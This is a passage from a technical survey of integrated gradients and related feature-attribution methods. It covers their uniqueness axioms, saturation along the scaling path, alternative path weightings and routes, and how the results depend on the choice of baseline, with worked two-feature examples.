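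The (1, 0) answer is also sensitive to small changes in the input. Integrated gradients give (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) but (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2) at both. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in any network with ReLUs or maxima. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, so do the attributions.

The Shapley value and integrated gradients differ more sharply on products. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value splits the output equally, while integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to x₁, in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive. Their view is reasonable if the goal is to measure how strongly the output depends on each feature, but setting either feature to zero still makes the output zero.

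Integrated gradients have a clearer advantage in computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, counted as 10,000 features, has 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 gradient computations. They also suspect that the Shapley value is less reliable because it uses strange inputs, in which some features have their real values and others their baseline values. This argument is weaker, because integrated gradients use very dark photographs, which are strange too.

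### Claims of uniqueness

The 2017 argument for integrated gradients had two steps, and neither holds as Sundararajan and colleagues stated it. They first claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the rule on unused features, which they took from a cost-sharing theorem that Friedman published in 2004. They then claimed that the straight path is the only path that preserves symmetry.

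Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem relies on assumptions that suit cost sharing but not neural networks. The theorem assumes that a larger order never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, so the method must allow negative attributions. Friedman also considers only monotone paths, on which no feature's value reverses direction.

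If attributions can be negative, paths that turn back also satisfy the four axioms. For example, suppose F = x₁x₂ and the path starts at (0, 0), goes once round the unit square through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (0, 1) to (1, 1). Feature x₁ gets 1 on each of the two trips along the top edge, and feature x₂ gets −1 on the way down the right-hand edge. The attributions are therefore 2 and −1, which add up to 1, the change in F. No monotone path, or average of monotone paths, could give a negative attribution here, because F never falls as either feature increases.

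Lundstrom and colleagues therefore call the claim false, not just unproved, if "path methods" means monotone paths and averages of them. They leave open whether some form of the claim is true if the term also includes paths that turn back.

They repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. For networks with smooth outputs, the methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function to the network, steep enough to make the output rise in every feature, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the linear function's contribution. A further theorem extends the result to ReLU networks, as long as the paths don't run along kinks.

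The Shapley value is also an average over monotone paths, so it passes the repaired test too. The repair identifies the family of methods that integrated gradients belong to, but gives no reason to prefer them to the others in that family.

The second step, on symmetry, has a gap that Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. Symmetry restricts a method only when two interchangeable features have equal inputs and equal baselines. With two features, a method could take the straight path in those cases and raise x₁ first in all others. To close the gap, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires attributions not to depend on units, so a temperature must get the same attribution in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. This requirement forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline, so a path that is straight in one case is straight in all.

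They prove several other characterizations, each of which leaves integrated gradients as the only method wherever the integral exists.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, zero for unused features, symmetric monotonicity |
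| All baseline methods, smooth functions only | Products split in proportion to powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The proportionality axiom says that if a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has an output of 3 at (1, 3). Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom by giving the features 0.75 and 2.25, while the Shapley value violates it by giving them 0.5 and 2.5. Proportional shares make sense for investors in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks less natural for a network.

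Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change from the baseline. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between baseline and input, its attribution per unit can't be greater either, even if the two features belong to different functions. This condition is easier to accept for a network, but it requires something close to an average of slopes, so anyone who already prefers the Shapley value has little reason to adopt it.

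Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method. In cost sharing, no rule can satisfy every desirable property, and they expect that axioms suited to other purposes would exclude integrated gradients.

### When interior gradients add nothing

For one class of networks, the gradients at scaled inputs contain no new information. Suppose that for every positive α

F(αx) = αᵏF(x)

for some fixed k of at least 1. Differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. On the left the chain rule brings out a factor α, and dividing by it gives

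∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

So every interior gradient is the plain gradient times a number. The integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, and with a baseline of zero

IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

This is gradient times input divided by k. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved the result in this form in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. The result also explains the split of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ above, where k is 101 and x₁ times its gradient is 100 times the output.

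A ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that units add to their weighted sums, has k = 1. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum in the first layer without changing its sign, so the same ReLUs stay on and their outputs double. The same happens in each later layer, and average and max pooling preserve the doubling, so the logits double too. No ReLU switches on or off as the input grows from near zero, so all the interior gradients are equal. Saturation like that of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) requires bias terms.

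The result applies to logits. Softmax scores still saturate because they can't exceed 1, however large the logits grow. With two classes, the softmax shrinks every feature's slope by the same factor, so the features keep their ranking at every α. With more classes, the gradient is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each competing class, and the weights change with α.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

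| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Gap between gradient times input and integrated gradients, with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered performance by between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The gap is an average relative difference, and the small gap that remains in the bias-free networks comes from approximating the integral with a sum. The gap is very large for the ordinary networks, so interior gradients do change the measured feature importance there.

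Hesse and colleagues needed about 128 gradient computations for the integral to converge, but only one for a bias-free network. This speedup matters most when training itself uses attributions, for instance to penalise reliance on unwanted features. They estimate that training ResNet-50 with 32-sample Expected Gradients, a variant that samples baselines, takes about 130 times as long as training it with their method.

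The formula requires a zero baseline and a network without biases, which must output zero for a zero input. Removing the biases produces a different network, so the formula doesn't help someone who has to explain a model with biases that is already in use. Hesse and colleagues advise first checking how much accuracy each new model loses without biases.

### Flat paths and lost interactions

The interior gradients for an input can all be zero even though the features affect the output elsewhere. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). Along the path between them, the ReLU's argument is −4 + 2α, which is negative for all α from 0 to 1, so every interior gradient and both attributions are zero. At (2.1, 0), however, the output is 0.1.

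Pramanik and colleagues count this as a failure, which is fair if attributions should reveal any feature that could matter. But the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to explain. Completeness guarantees that if the whole path is flat, the score is the same at both ends. Similarly, in their second case, smooth units such as log(1 + eᶻ) have tiny but nonzero slopes when z is very negative, and attributions along such a path are small because the output hardly changes. The example shows that an attribution of zero doesn't prove that a feature wouldn't matter at other values, and that a badly placed baseline can leave nothing to attribute.

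A more basic limit is that one number per feature can't express how features work together. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give each feature 1/2 for both x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, even though the features contribute separately only in the average. The individual interior gradients keep some information about interactions that averaging removes, because the gradient of the product is (α, α) and grows along the path, while that of the average stays at (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they haven't addressed interactions.

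*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that per-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions of a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing scores to groups of features instead, and gives a positive result for this approach.

### Questions that attributions can't answer

Many people want attributions so they can decide what to change. A loan applicant may ask whether to raise or lower some feature, and a hospital may ask whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can't reliably answer such questions. Their result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

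A feature can have the same attribution in two models that respond to it in opposite ways near the input. For example, suppose models A and B each take a single feature x, with baseline 0 and input 1. Model A is F(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 1 in both models. Near the input, however, raising x raises the output of A and lowers that of B.

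Any rule that uses only the attribution to output "rising" or "falling", possibly with some randomness, has the same input for A and B. It therefore outputs "rising" with the same probability r for both, so it is right about A with probability r and about B with probability 1 − r. Its worst-case probabilities of being right about rising models and about falling models therefore add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

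Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with any number of features, for every local behaviour and every attribution value, some model has that behaviour near the input and assigns a feature that value. Models with any two local behaviours can therefore have the same attribution. The proof needs linearity only for functions without interactions between features. They use it to add terms in other features without changing the first feature's attribution.

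The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies outside the range of values that the question is about, as a black image normally does. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions like B, which bend between the baseline and the input. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and dividing the attribution by the difference between the input and the baseline gives the exact slope.

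For small enough changes in a feature, the plain gradient provably does better. It is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient can perfectly separate models that react to a tiny change in a feature from models that react much less, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. The theorem does not apply to the full set of interior gradients, because the set includes the plain gradient, at α = 1. The information is lost only when the gradients are added up. For larger changes, the plain gradient has no guarantee either.

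These are worst-case results, and B might not resemble trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common. One is a proof that, for the models axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their stated condition on the baseline is too weak to guarantee this. When n = 2, a fixed baseline of 0.8 meets the condition, but the sign is wrong for only about 2% of draws. The bound holds if the baselines also average zero.

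The other evidence comes from experiments with ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. One feature at a time was changed by up to 10% of its range in either direction, to test whether attributions predicted which way the output would change and whether it would be unusually responsive. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on images.

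Part of the poor result for integrated gradients may come from how the attributions were interpreted. A positive attribution was taken to mean that raising the feature raises the output. This is wrong whenever the feature is below its baseline, because input minus baseline is then negative. For F = x with a baseline of 0, the attribution at x = −1 is −1, although the slope is 1. In the tables, a baseline of zero was the mean of each feature, so many values were below it. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids the problem and generally did better, but the results were still often close to guessing.

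Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a feature directly by changing it and running the network again. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a network whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed to guarantee this grows exponentially with the number of features tested.

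## What networks do as the input is scaled up

The plain gradient misses a feature's contribution if the output has levelled off before the input reaches full strength. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues plotted network outputs against the scaling factor α to find out how often this happens in trained networks.

### Where the curves flatten

When GoogLeNet was given copies of 30 random ImageNet images scaled by a factor α, its softmax score for the top class flattened as α increased for all 30 images. Most of the scores flattened by about α = 0.2, a fifth of the original brightness. The softmax's upper limit of 1 can't fully explain this, because some scores levelled off well below 1, and the logits, which have no upper limit, flattened too.

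The layers inside the network behaved similarly. For each layer, the researchers compared the units' outputs for the scaled image with those for the full image, using the ordinary distance and the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists of outputs are proportional. Both distances leveled off at high α. In the deepest layer they examined, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance was below 0.01 for α above 0.6.

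A small cosine distance is weak evidence of saturation by itself. In a network without biases, where every unit's output grows in proportion to the input, the cosine distance would be zero at every α even though no unit's output had levelled off. The ordinary distance is better evidence because it also reflects changes in size.

Saturation was much milder in the network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For about two dozen active molecules, the score flattened only between α = 0.9 and α = 1. The sum of the gradients still varied considerably along the path, so its value at α = 1 doesn't represent its values at smaller α.

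For the LSTM language model, the researchers took 20 passages of text and scaled the embeddings of the first ten words in each. All but one of the curves for the next word's score started near zero, varied in the middle and levelled off close to α = 1. The exception started well above zero. Its next word was the placeholder for anything outside the network's vocabulary, which the network apparently scores highly when it has no information, so an all-zero input is not neutral for every output.

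So the output was flat at the actual input in all three networks, but the flat part of the path varied greatly in length. The α = 0.2 figure applies to one image classifier.

### What Sundararajan and colleagues made of it

"Gradients of Counterfactuals" concludes that there is "a lot more activity in the network" when the input's scaling factor α is low, so it treats the gradients there as decisive.

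Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. This would explain why an accurate network can have many saturated units, even though such units are known to hinder training. They didn't check this by following a network through training.

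They also presume that the training images included some dark ones, which would make GoogLeNet robust to changes in brightness. This suggests that the curves may be flat simply because the network ignores overall brightness. A dim photograph of a camera still shows a camera, and a network that has learned this should give the dim and bright versions similar scores. It could still be very sensitive to other changes. Scaling changes all the features together, so a flat curve can't show that the gradient of each feature is small.

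### Large gradients where the output is flat

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the gradients themselves in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. Using three ImageNet classifiers and 2,500 validation images, they computed integrated gradients of the correct class's logit with 200 steps and an all-zero baseline, which appears grey in their pictures.

For each image, they split the integral at the smallest α where the logit had completed 90% of its rise from baseline to input. By completeness, the attributions from before the split add up to 90% of the rise, and those from after it to the remaining 10%. One would therefore expect the steep part before the split to dominate the result.

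To compare the parts, they treated each set of attributions as a vector. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared attributions, measures its overall size. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Network | α at the split | Norm of flat part ÷ norm of steep part | Similarity of steep part to full result | Similarity of flat part to full result | Similarity of steep part to flat part |
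|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

For Inception-v3, the flat part of the path accounts for a tenth of the logit's rise, but its attributions have about 2.5 times the norm of the steep part's. The imbalance remains when the split is moved to 99% of the rise, which is at α = 0.49 on average. The attributions after that point still have 1.57 times the norm of those before it, though the logit has only 1% of its rise left.

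Miglani and colleagues count the flat part's greater similarity to the full result as additional evidence, but it isn't independent, because the full result is the sum of the two parts and a sum of two vectors always points closer to the longer one. The low similarity between the two parts does show that the flat part ranks the features quite differently from the other part, so including it changes the map.

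Much of the imbalance comes from the length of the flat part. For Inception-v3, the flat part covers 0.72 of the path, about 2.6 times as much as the steep part, so the two contribute roughly equally per unit of α. Length doesn't explain the result for VGG-19, where the parts are almost equally long but the flat part still has 1.73 times the norm. Miglani and colleagues report that individual gradients are smaller on the flat part. If so, they must point in more similar directions from step to step, so that they cancel less when added.

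The split guarantees only that the net change after it is small. A logit that rose to 150% of its final value and then fell back would cross the 90% mark early, and most of its total movement would count as the "flat" part. In the example Miglani and colleagues plot, a picture of a harvester, the logit rises until about α = 0.33 and then stays nearly constant.

### How the gradients cancel

The output's slope along the path, dg/dα, is the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ over all features. These terms can be positive or negative, so the slope can be close to zero even when individual terms are large. An image has enough features for this to happen by chance. If 150,528 terms had equal sizes and random signs, their sum would typically be about 390 times smaller than the sum of their sizes.

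The two-feature network from earlier, F = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂), doesn't show this effect, because its gradient is zero once the output is flat. Adding a term in which the features oppose each other does:

H(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂) + 3(x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the two features are equal everywhere on the path, so the new term is always zero. The output still rises to 1 by α = 1/3 and stays there, but the gradients are (5, −2) during the rise and (3, −3) afterward.

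| Part of the path | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, α below 1/3 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Flat, α above 1/3 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Whole path | 3.67 | −2.67 | 1 |

The flat part adds nothing to the total but has 1.6 times the norm of the steep part. Its attributions are still meaningful. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, so x₂ holds the output down, and most of the evidence for this comes from the flat part. Large gradients on a flat stretch can be noise or can come from features with opposing effects.

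In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) attribute these large gradients mainly to noise. They report that the gradient's norm is about ten times as large as the slope along the path. For one image, the slope was close to zero from α = 0.3 onwards while the gradients stayed large. They think this happens because a short step off the path can lead to images with much higher or lower scores, so the output is steep in directions the path doesn't follow.

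Kapishnikov and colleagues found that these sideways gradients often don't average out across α, because gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated. An irrelevant pixel's contributions would have to cancel across steps for its attribution to be zero. A flat output doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires contributions to cancel across features at each step.

So "saturation" covers two different conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it as a near-zero slope for a feature around the input, and recommends integrating along the path to reduce its effects. This helps if the slopes are larger elsewhere on the path, but not if the output is flat because large slopes cancel, since the integral includes those slopes too.

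Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found near-zero gradients along parts of the path in a language model. They studied connections between components inside GPT-2, on a task of completing sentences with the right person's name. They measured how the gradient of a task performance score changed along a path between a connection's activation on the original prompt and its activation on an altered one. For the connection they plot, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and larger in between. They used only five steps, so each near-zero stretch is based on one or two points. Zhang and colleagues say these stretches make the attributions inaccurate, but a gradient of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the main harm is that fewer of the five steps provide information.

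### Logits and softmax scores

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pixel importance in the camera photograph was nearly zero at high α, but in 2020, Miglani and colleagues found large gradients at high α. The most likely reason for this apparent conflict is that the earlier plot used the softmax score and the later measurements used the logit.

Let S be the softmax score of the class in question. Its gradient is

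∇S = S(1 − S) · (gradient of the class's logit − weighted average gradient of the other logits)

Each competing class's weight is its share of the remaining score, 1 − S. The factor S(1 − S) peaks at a score of 0.5 and is only about 0.006 at the camera's score of 0.9938, so large logit gradients at the end of the path become small softmax gradients. The factor is also small at the start, where the score is near zero, so integrated gradients of a softmax score give most weight to the part of the path where the score is intermediate.

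Miglani and colleagues derive the factor but don't repeat their measurements with softmax scores, and the two studies used different networks and baselines. The formula therefore shows that the results are compatible, but not that the softmax accounts for the entire difference.

The softmax suppresses large, cancelling gradients on the flat part of the curve only when the prediction levels off close to 1. If the score levels off at 0.5, the softmax factor is at its maximum there and shrinks these gradients least. Some of the 30 curves from 2016 levelled off well below 1, but Sundararajan and colleagues plot the size of the gradients for only one GoogLeNet image, the camera.

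The factor S(1 − S) also complicates a second LSTM example, in which the network gave the word "ual" a score of only 0.0062 in a passage where it had already occurred once. Integrated gradients gave the earlier "ual" the largest attribution, 0.0042, while the plain gradient ranked "after" above it. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the tiny plain gradients to saturation. But S(1 − S) is as small at 0.0062 as at 0.9938, so the low score would make the gradients small even if the curve were steep.

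### Giving parts of the path different weights

One remedy is to keep the straight path and weight its gradients unequally. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* gives a formula for the total of the attributions under any weight w(α):

total = ∫₀¹ w(α) · dg/dα dα

The total equals the change in output if the weight is 1 everywhere, or at least wherever the output is changing. With other weights, the two match only by coincidence.

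Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which sets the weight to 1 before the split and 0 after it. It leaves out the later gradients because the output hardly changes after the split and the maps from that part look noisier. Gradients from the earlier part also ranked pixels better in a removal test. In the example F, the output reaches 0.9 at α = 0.3, so the attributions are 0.6 and 0.3. They add up to 90% of the output, as intended.

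However, Split IG also discards real opposition between features. For H, it gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.6, and the second greatly understates how far x₂ lowers the output. Split IG also violates linearity. The term 3(x₁ − x₂) has attributions of 3 and −3 under integrated gradients, but adding it to F changes the Split IG attributions by only 0.9 and −0.9. Miglani and colleagues suggest Split IG as a comparison when the flat part contributes a lot, and advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path first.

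Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the cut-off with a continuous weight, the output's own slope:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dg/dα dα

They conjecture that a gradient's importance should be proportional to its effect on the output. They also propose as an axiom that a point on the path should contribute to the result exactly when the output's slope there isn't zero. Their method satisfies this axiom, but they are wrong to call it the only one that can, because weighting by the square of the slope would satisfy it too.

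The example F disproves Walker and colleagues' claim that their method keeps completeness if the output never falls. F's output never falls, and its slope is 3 until α = 1/3, so the attributions are 2 × 3 × 1/3 = 2 and 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1. They add up to 3, but the output rises by only 1.

Their proof changes the variable of integration from α to the output. The features no longer change at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ with respect to the new variable, but the proof keeps this factor. In the example, the output rises fully while the features move a third of the way, and multiplying by the missing 1/3 would turn 2 and 1 back into 2/3 and 1/3.

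In general, the attributions add up to the integral of the squared slope. This total has the wrong units, since doubling the network's output quadruples every attribution, and it can be far too large. In one of the paper's examples, the logit rises from 0 to 7.2 before α = 0.2, so the attributions must add up to at least 7.2² / 0.2, or about 259. Dividing them all by a constant would correct the total without changing the ranking.

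Rescaling can't correct contributions that have the wrong sign. Suppose a network has one feature and its output rises with slope 2 until α = 0.75, then falls with slope −2. With integrated gradients, the rise contributes 1.5 and the fall contributes −0.5. Slope weighting multiplies the fall's negative gradient by a negative weight, so the fall contributes +1 and increases the feature's attribution.

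Slope weighting also needs many sample points where the output is steep. Walker and colleagues first run the network at evenly spaced points to find where the logit rises, then give each interval a number of gradient computations proportional to the logit's growth there. In the example above, 31 of the 50 points fall below α = 0.2. Walker and colleagues report that 50 points placed this way give a map as good as 600 evenly spaced ones.

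*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* weights each gradient by α when the baselines are evenly spread. This gives more weight to the opposite end of the path, where image classifiers are flat. The paper justifies this weighting as a way to reduce noise. If the random noise in each gradient is independent of the noise at other steps, the variance of an attribution falls to a third. Simulations with three simple functions gave variance ratios between 0.33 and 0.34.

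But the weight also shrinks the attributions. If a feature's slope is constant, its attribution halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by 15% relative to the attribution. In the example F, the attributions shrink to a sixth, and the relative noise grows by a factor of about 3.5. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because Kapishnikov and colleagues observed correlated gradients.

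### Changing the route

Other methods replace the straight line with a different path, and completeness still holds as long as the path runs from the baseline to the input.

At each step, Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradients towards their values in the input, usually the lowest 10% of those that haven't reached them yet. Each feature therefore tends to change while the output is insensitive to it, which limits how much spurious gradient it accumulates. Ideally the path would minimise the sum of the absolute contributions of all the features, but finding that path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG makes the best local choice.

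This choice can reverse a ranking that looks correct. In the example F, the gradient at the baseline is (2, 1), so x₂ moves first. The output reaches 1 when x₂ does, so moving x₁ afterwards has no effect. Guided IG therefore attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, even though the output is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Guided IG had no noise to avoid here, since the absolute contributions add up to 1 on every path that raises both features steadily.

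Kapishnikov and colleagues offer a way to limit such detours by forcing the path to meet the straight line at chosen points. With one point halfway along the line, the attributions for F both become 1/2. Adding more points brings the attributions closer to those of integrated gradients. The steps for a single image can't run in parallel because each depends on the gradient at the previous step.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, build the path backwards from the input. They choose a reference image from another class and change the input step by step, each time in the direction that most quickly brings the network's internal representation of it closer to that of the reference. The points visited form the path, and the last one becomes the baseline. Zhuo and Ge reason that a flat stretch means the path and the gradient point in dissimilar directions, so a path that follows a gradient should leave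 it quickly.

One of their examples is max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). On the straight path from zero, x₁ is always the larger of the two values, so x₂ gets an attribution of zero. Their path runs between (3, 3) and (0, 1) and gives x₂ some of the attribution. Both the new baseline and the new route affect this result, and completeness now refers to the change in output from that baseline rather than from the reference image.

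The method needs a usable gradient at the input to take its first step. If the representation is the output itself, the gradient of F at (1, 1) is zero, so the method has no direction to follow. A real network's gradient is rarely exactly zero, and Zhuo and Ge rescale each step so that a small gradient still moves the image. But the path starts from gradients that saturation can make uninformative.

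Zhang and colleagues use a similar path for the connections inside GPT-2. They average the gradients along the bent path but multiply the average by the difference between the two activations. The chain rule multiplies each gradient by the change at its own step, so their scores needn't add up to the change in output.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses a path that brings in the strongest components first, on the grounds that networks react erratically to fine detail. The path doesn't depend on the network. With the default settings, the strongest component grows between α = 0 and 0.4, and a component half as strong grows between α = 0.3 and 0.7. A different setting gives the straight-line path.

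For any number of components, the strongest ones approximate the difference between input and baseline with the smallest possible squared error. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't make the attributions faithful to the network. A partial sum of components can also overshoot. In a two-by-two image with pixel brightnesses 1, 1, 1 and 0, the black pixel brightens to about 0.4 along this route and then darkens again, so it can receive an attribution even with a black baseline. This may be an advantage where darkness matters, since the straight path never gives such a pixel an attribution. However, the route isn't monotone, so an attribution can be negative even if the output never falls as any feature increases.

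### Dividing up the output's change at each step

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path but divide the output's change among the features differently. They found that the output, averaged over 100 ImageNet images, was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. They want the flat stretches at both ends to contribute little and the steep stretch to highlight the features that matter.

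At each step they take the change in output and split it using positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour large gradients. The formula gives the most even weights possible for a required level of average squared gradient. If the output doesn't change during a step, that step adds nothing to the attributions, however large its gradients are. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions add up to the change in output.

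With the usual setting, τ = 3, the attributions for F are 0.73 and 0.27. The exponential of zero is 1, so a feature that the network ignores still gets a positive weight. If F had a third input that it never used, that input would receive 16% of the output. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature that lowers the output gets positive credit whenever the output rises. An earlier method, IDGI, makes the weights proportional to the squared gradients themselves, which gives unused features zero weight but also removes the signs.

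Myana and colleagues prove that a higher temperature lowers the limit on how much the weights can vary when the input changes slightly. At a very high temperature, all features get the same weight, so the map is perfectly stable but doesn't show which features matter. Stability therefore can't show that the temperature is right, and they choose it by experiment.

The table shows the results of applying all these methods to F and H at (1, 1). For IG², the output serves as the representation and (0, 0) as the reference. For the spectral route, the two features form a single row of pixels.

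| Method | Attributions for F | Total | Attributions for H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 | (3.67, −2.67) | 1 |
| Split IG | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.9 | (1.50, −0.60) | 0.9 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | (2, 1) | 3 | (5, −2) | 3 |
| Path-sampled, evenly spread | (0.11, 0.06) | 0.17 | (1.61, −1.44) | 0.17 |
| Guided IG | (0, 1) | 1 | (3, −2) | 1 |
| IG² | undefined | – | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 |
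| Spectral | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 | (3.67, −2.67) | 1 |
| Entropy-regularized, τ = 3 | (0.73, 0.27) | 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1 |

The entropy-regularized method removes the cancelling gradients in H most thoroughly, but it also leaves x₂ with almost no attribution, even though removing x₂ would quadruple the output. IG² gives x₂ a positive attribution because its path ends at a baseline where x₂ is 1.17, higher than in the input. A method that suppresses gradients because they cancel can't distinguish irrelevant pixels from features that really oppose each other.

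## How the result depends on the baseline

Integrated gradients divide the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline among the input features. The user chooses the baseline, and a different choice can move all of the attribution from one feature to another, even for the same network and input.

### What a baseline has to do

In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame. People blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues want the network to score the baseline close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole prediction. They also want the baseline to carry no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input.

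A score near zero doesn't guarantee a lack of signal. Very small, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If the altered picture were used as the baseline for an elephant photograph, traces of the microscope could appear in the attributions. In object recognition, a black image has both a near-zero score and no signal, and so does random noise. Sundararajan and colleagues lean towards black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, but this doesn't show that the attributions are more accurate.

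Many baselines can still meet the two conditions. Suppose an image has two pixels, an object x₁ and its background x₂, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The score for a dark object on a light background is F = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The input is (0, 1), which scores 1. Every blank image scores zero because its pixels are equal.

| Baseline | Score of baseline | Attribution of object | Attribution of background |
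|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### Features that match the baseline

The object gets zero in the first row because the formula for integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any feature at its baseline value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this effect in a photograph of a killer whale, where a black baseline leaves the black parts of the whale dark in the map. A baseline of any other single colour hides that colour in the same way. The paper also describes a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, that feature gets no attribution, even if it is the reason the network predicts danger.

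This is partly intended, since a missing feature shouldn't get credit. But the number used to mark a feature as missing may also be a value that the network treats as informative.

The plain gradient needs no baseline and avoids the problem. In the two-pixel example it is (−1, 1), so both pixels look equally important. Gradient times input gives (0, 1), the same result as with a black baseline. The first pixel's zero comes from the multiplication, not the averaging, since the averaged interior gradients are also (−1, 1).

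### Other baselines for photographs

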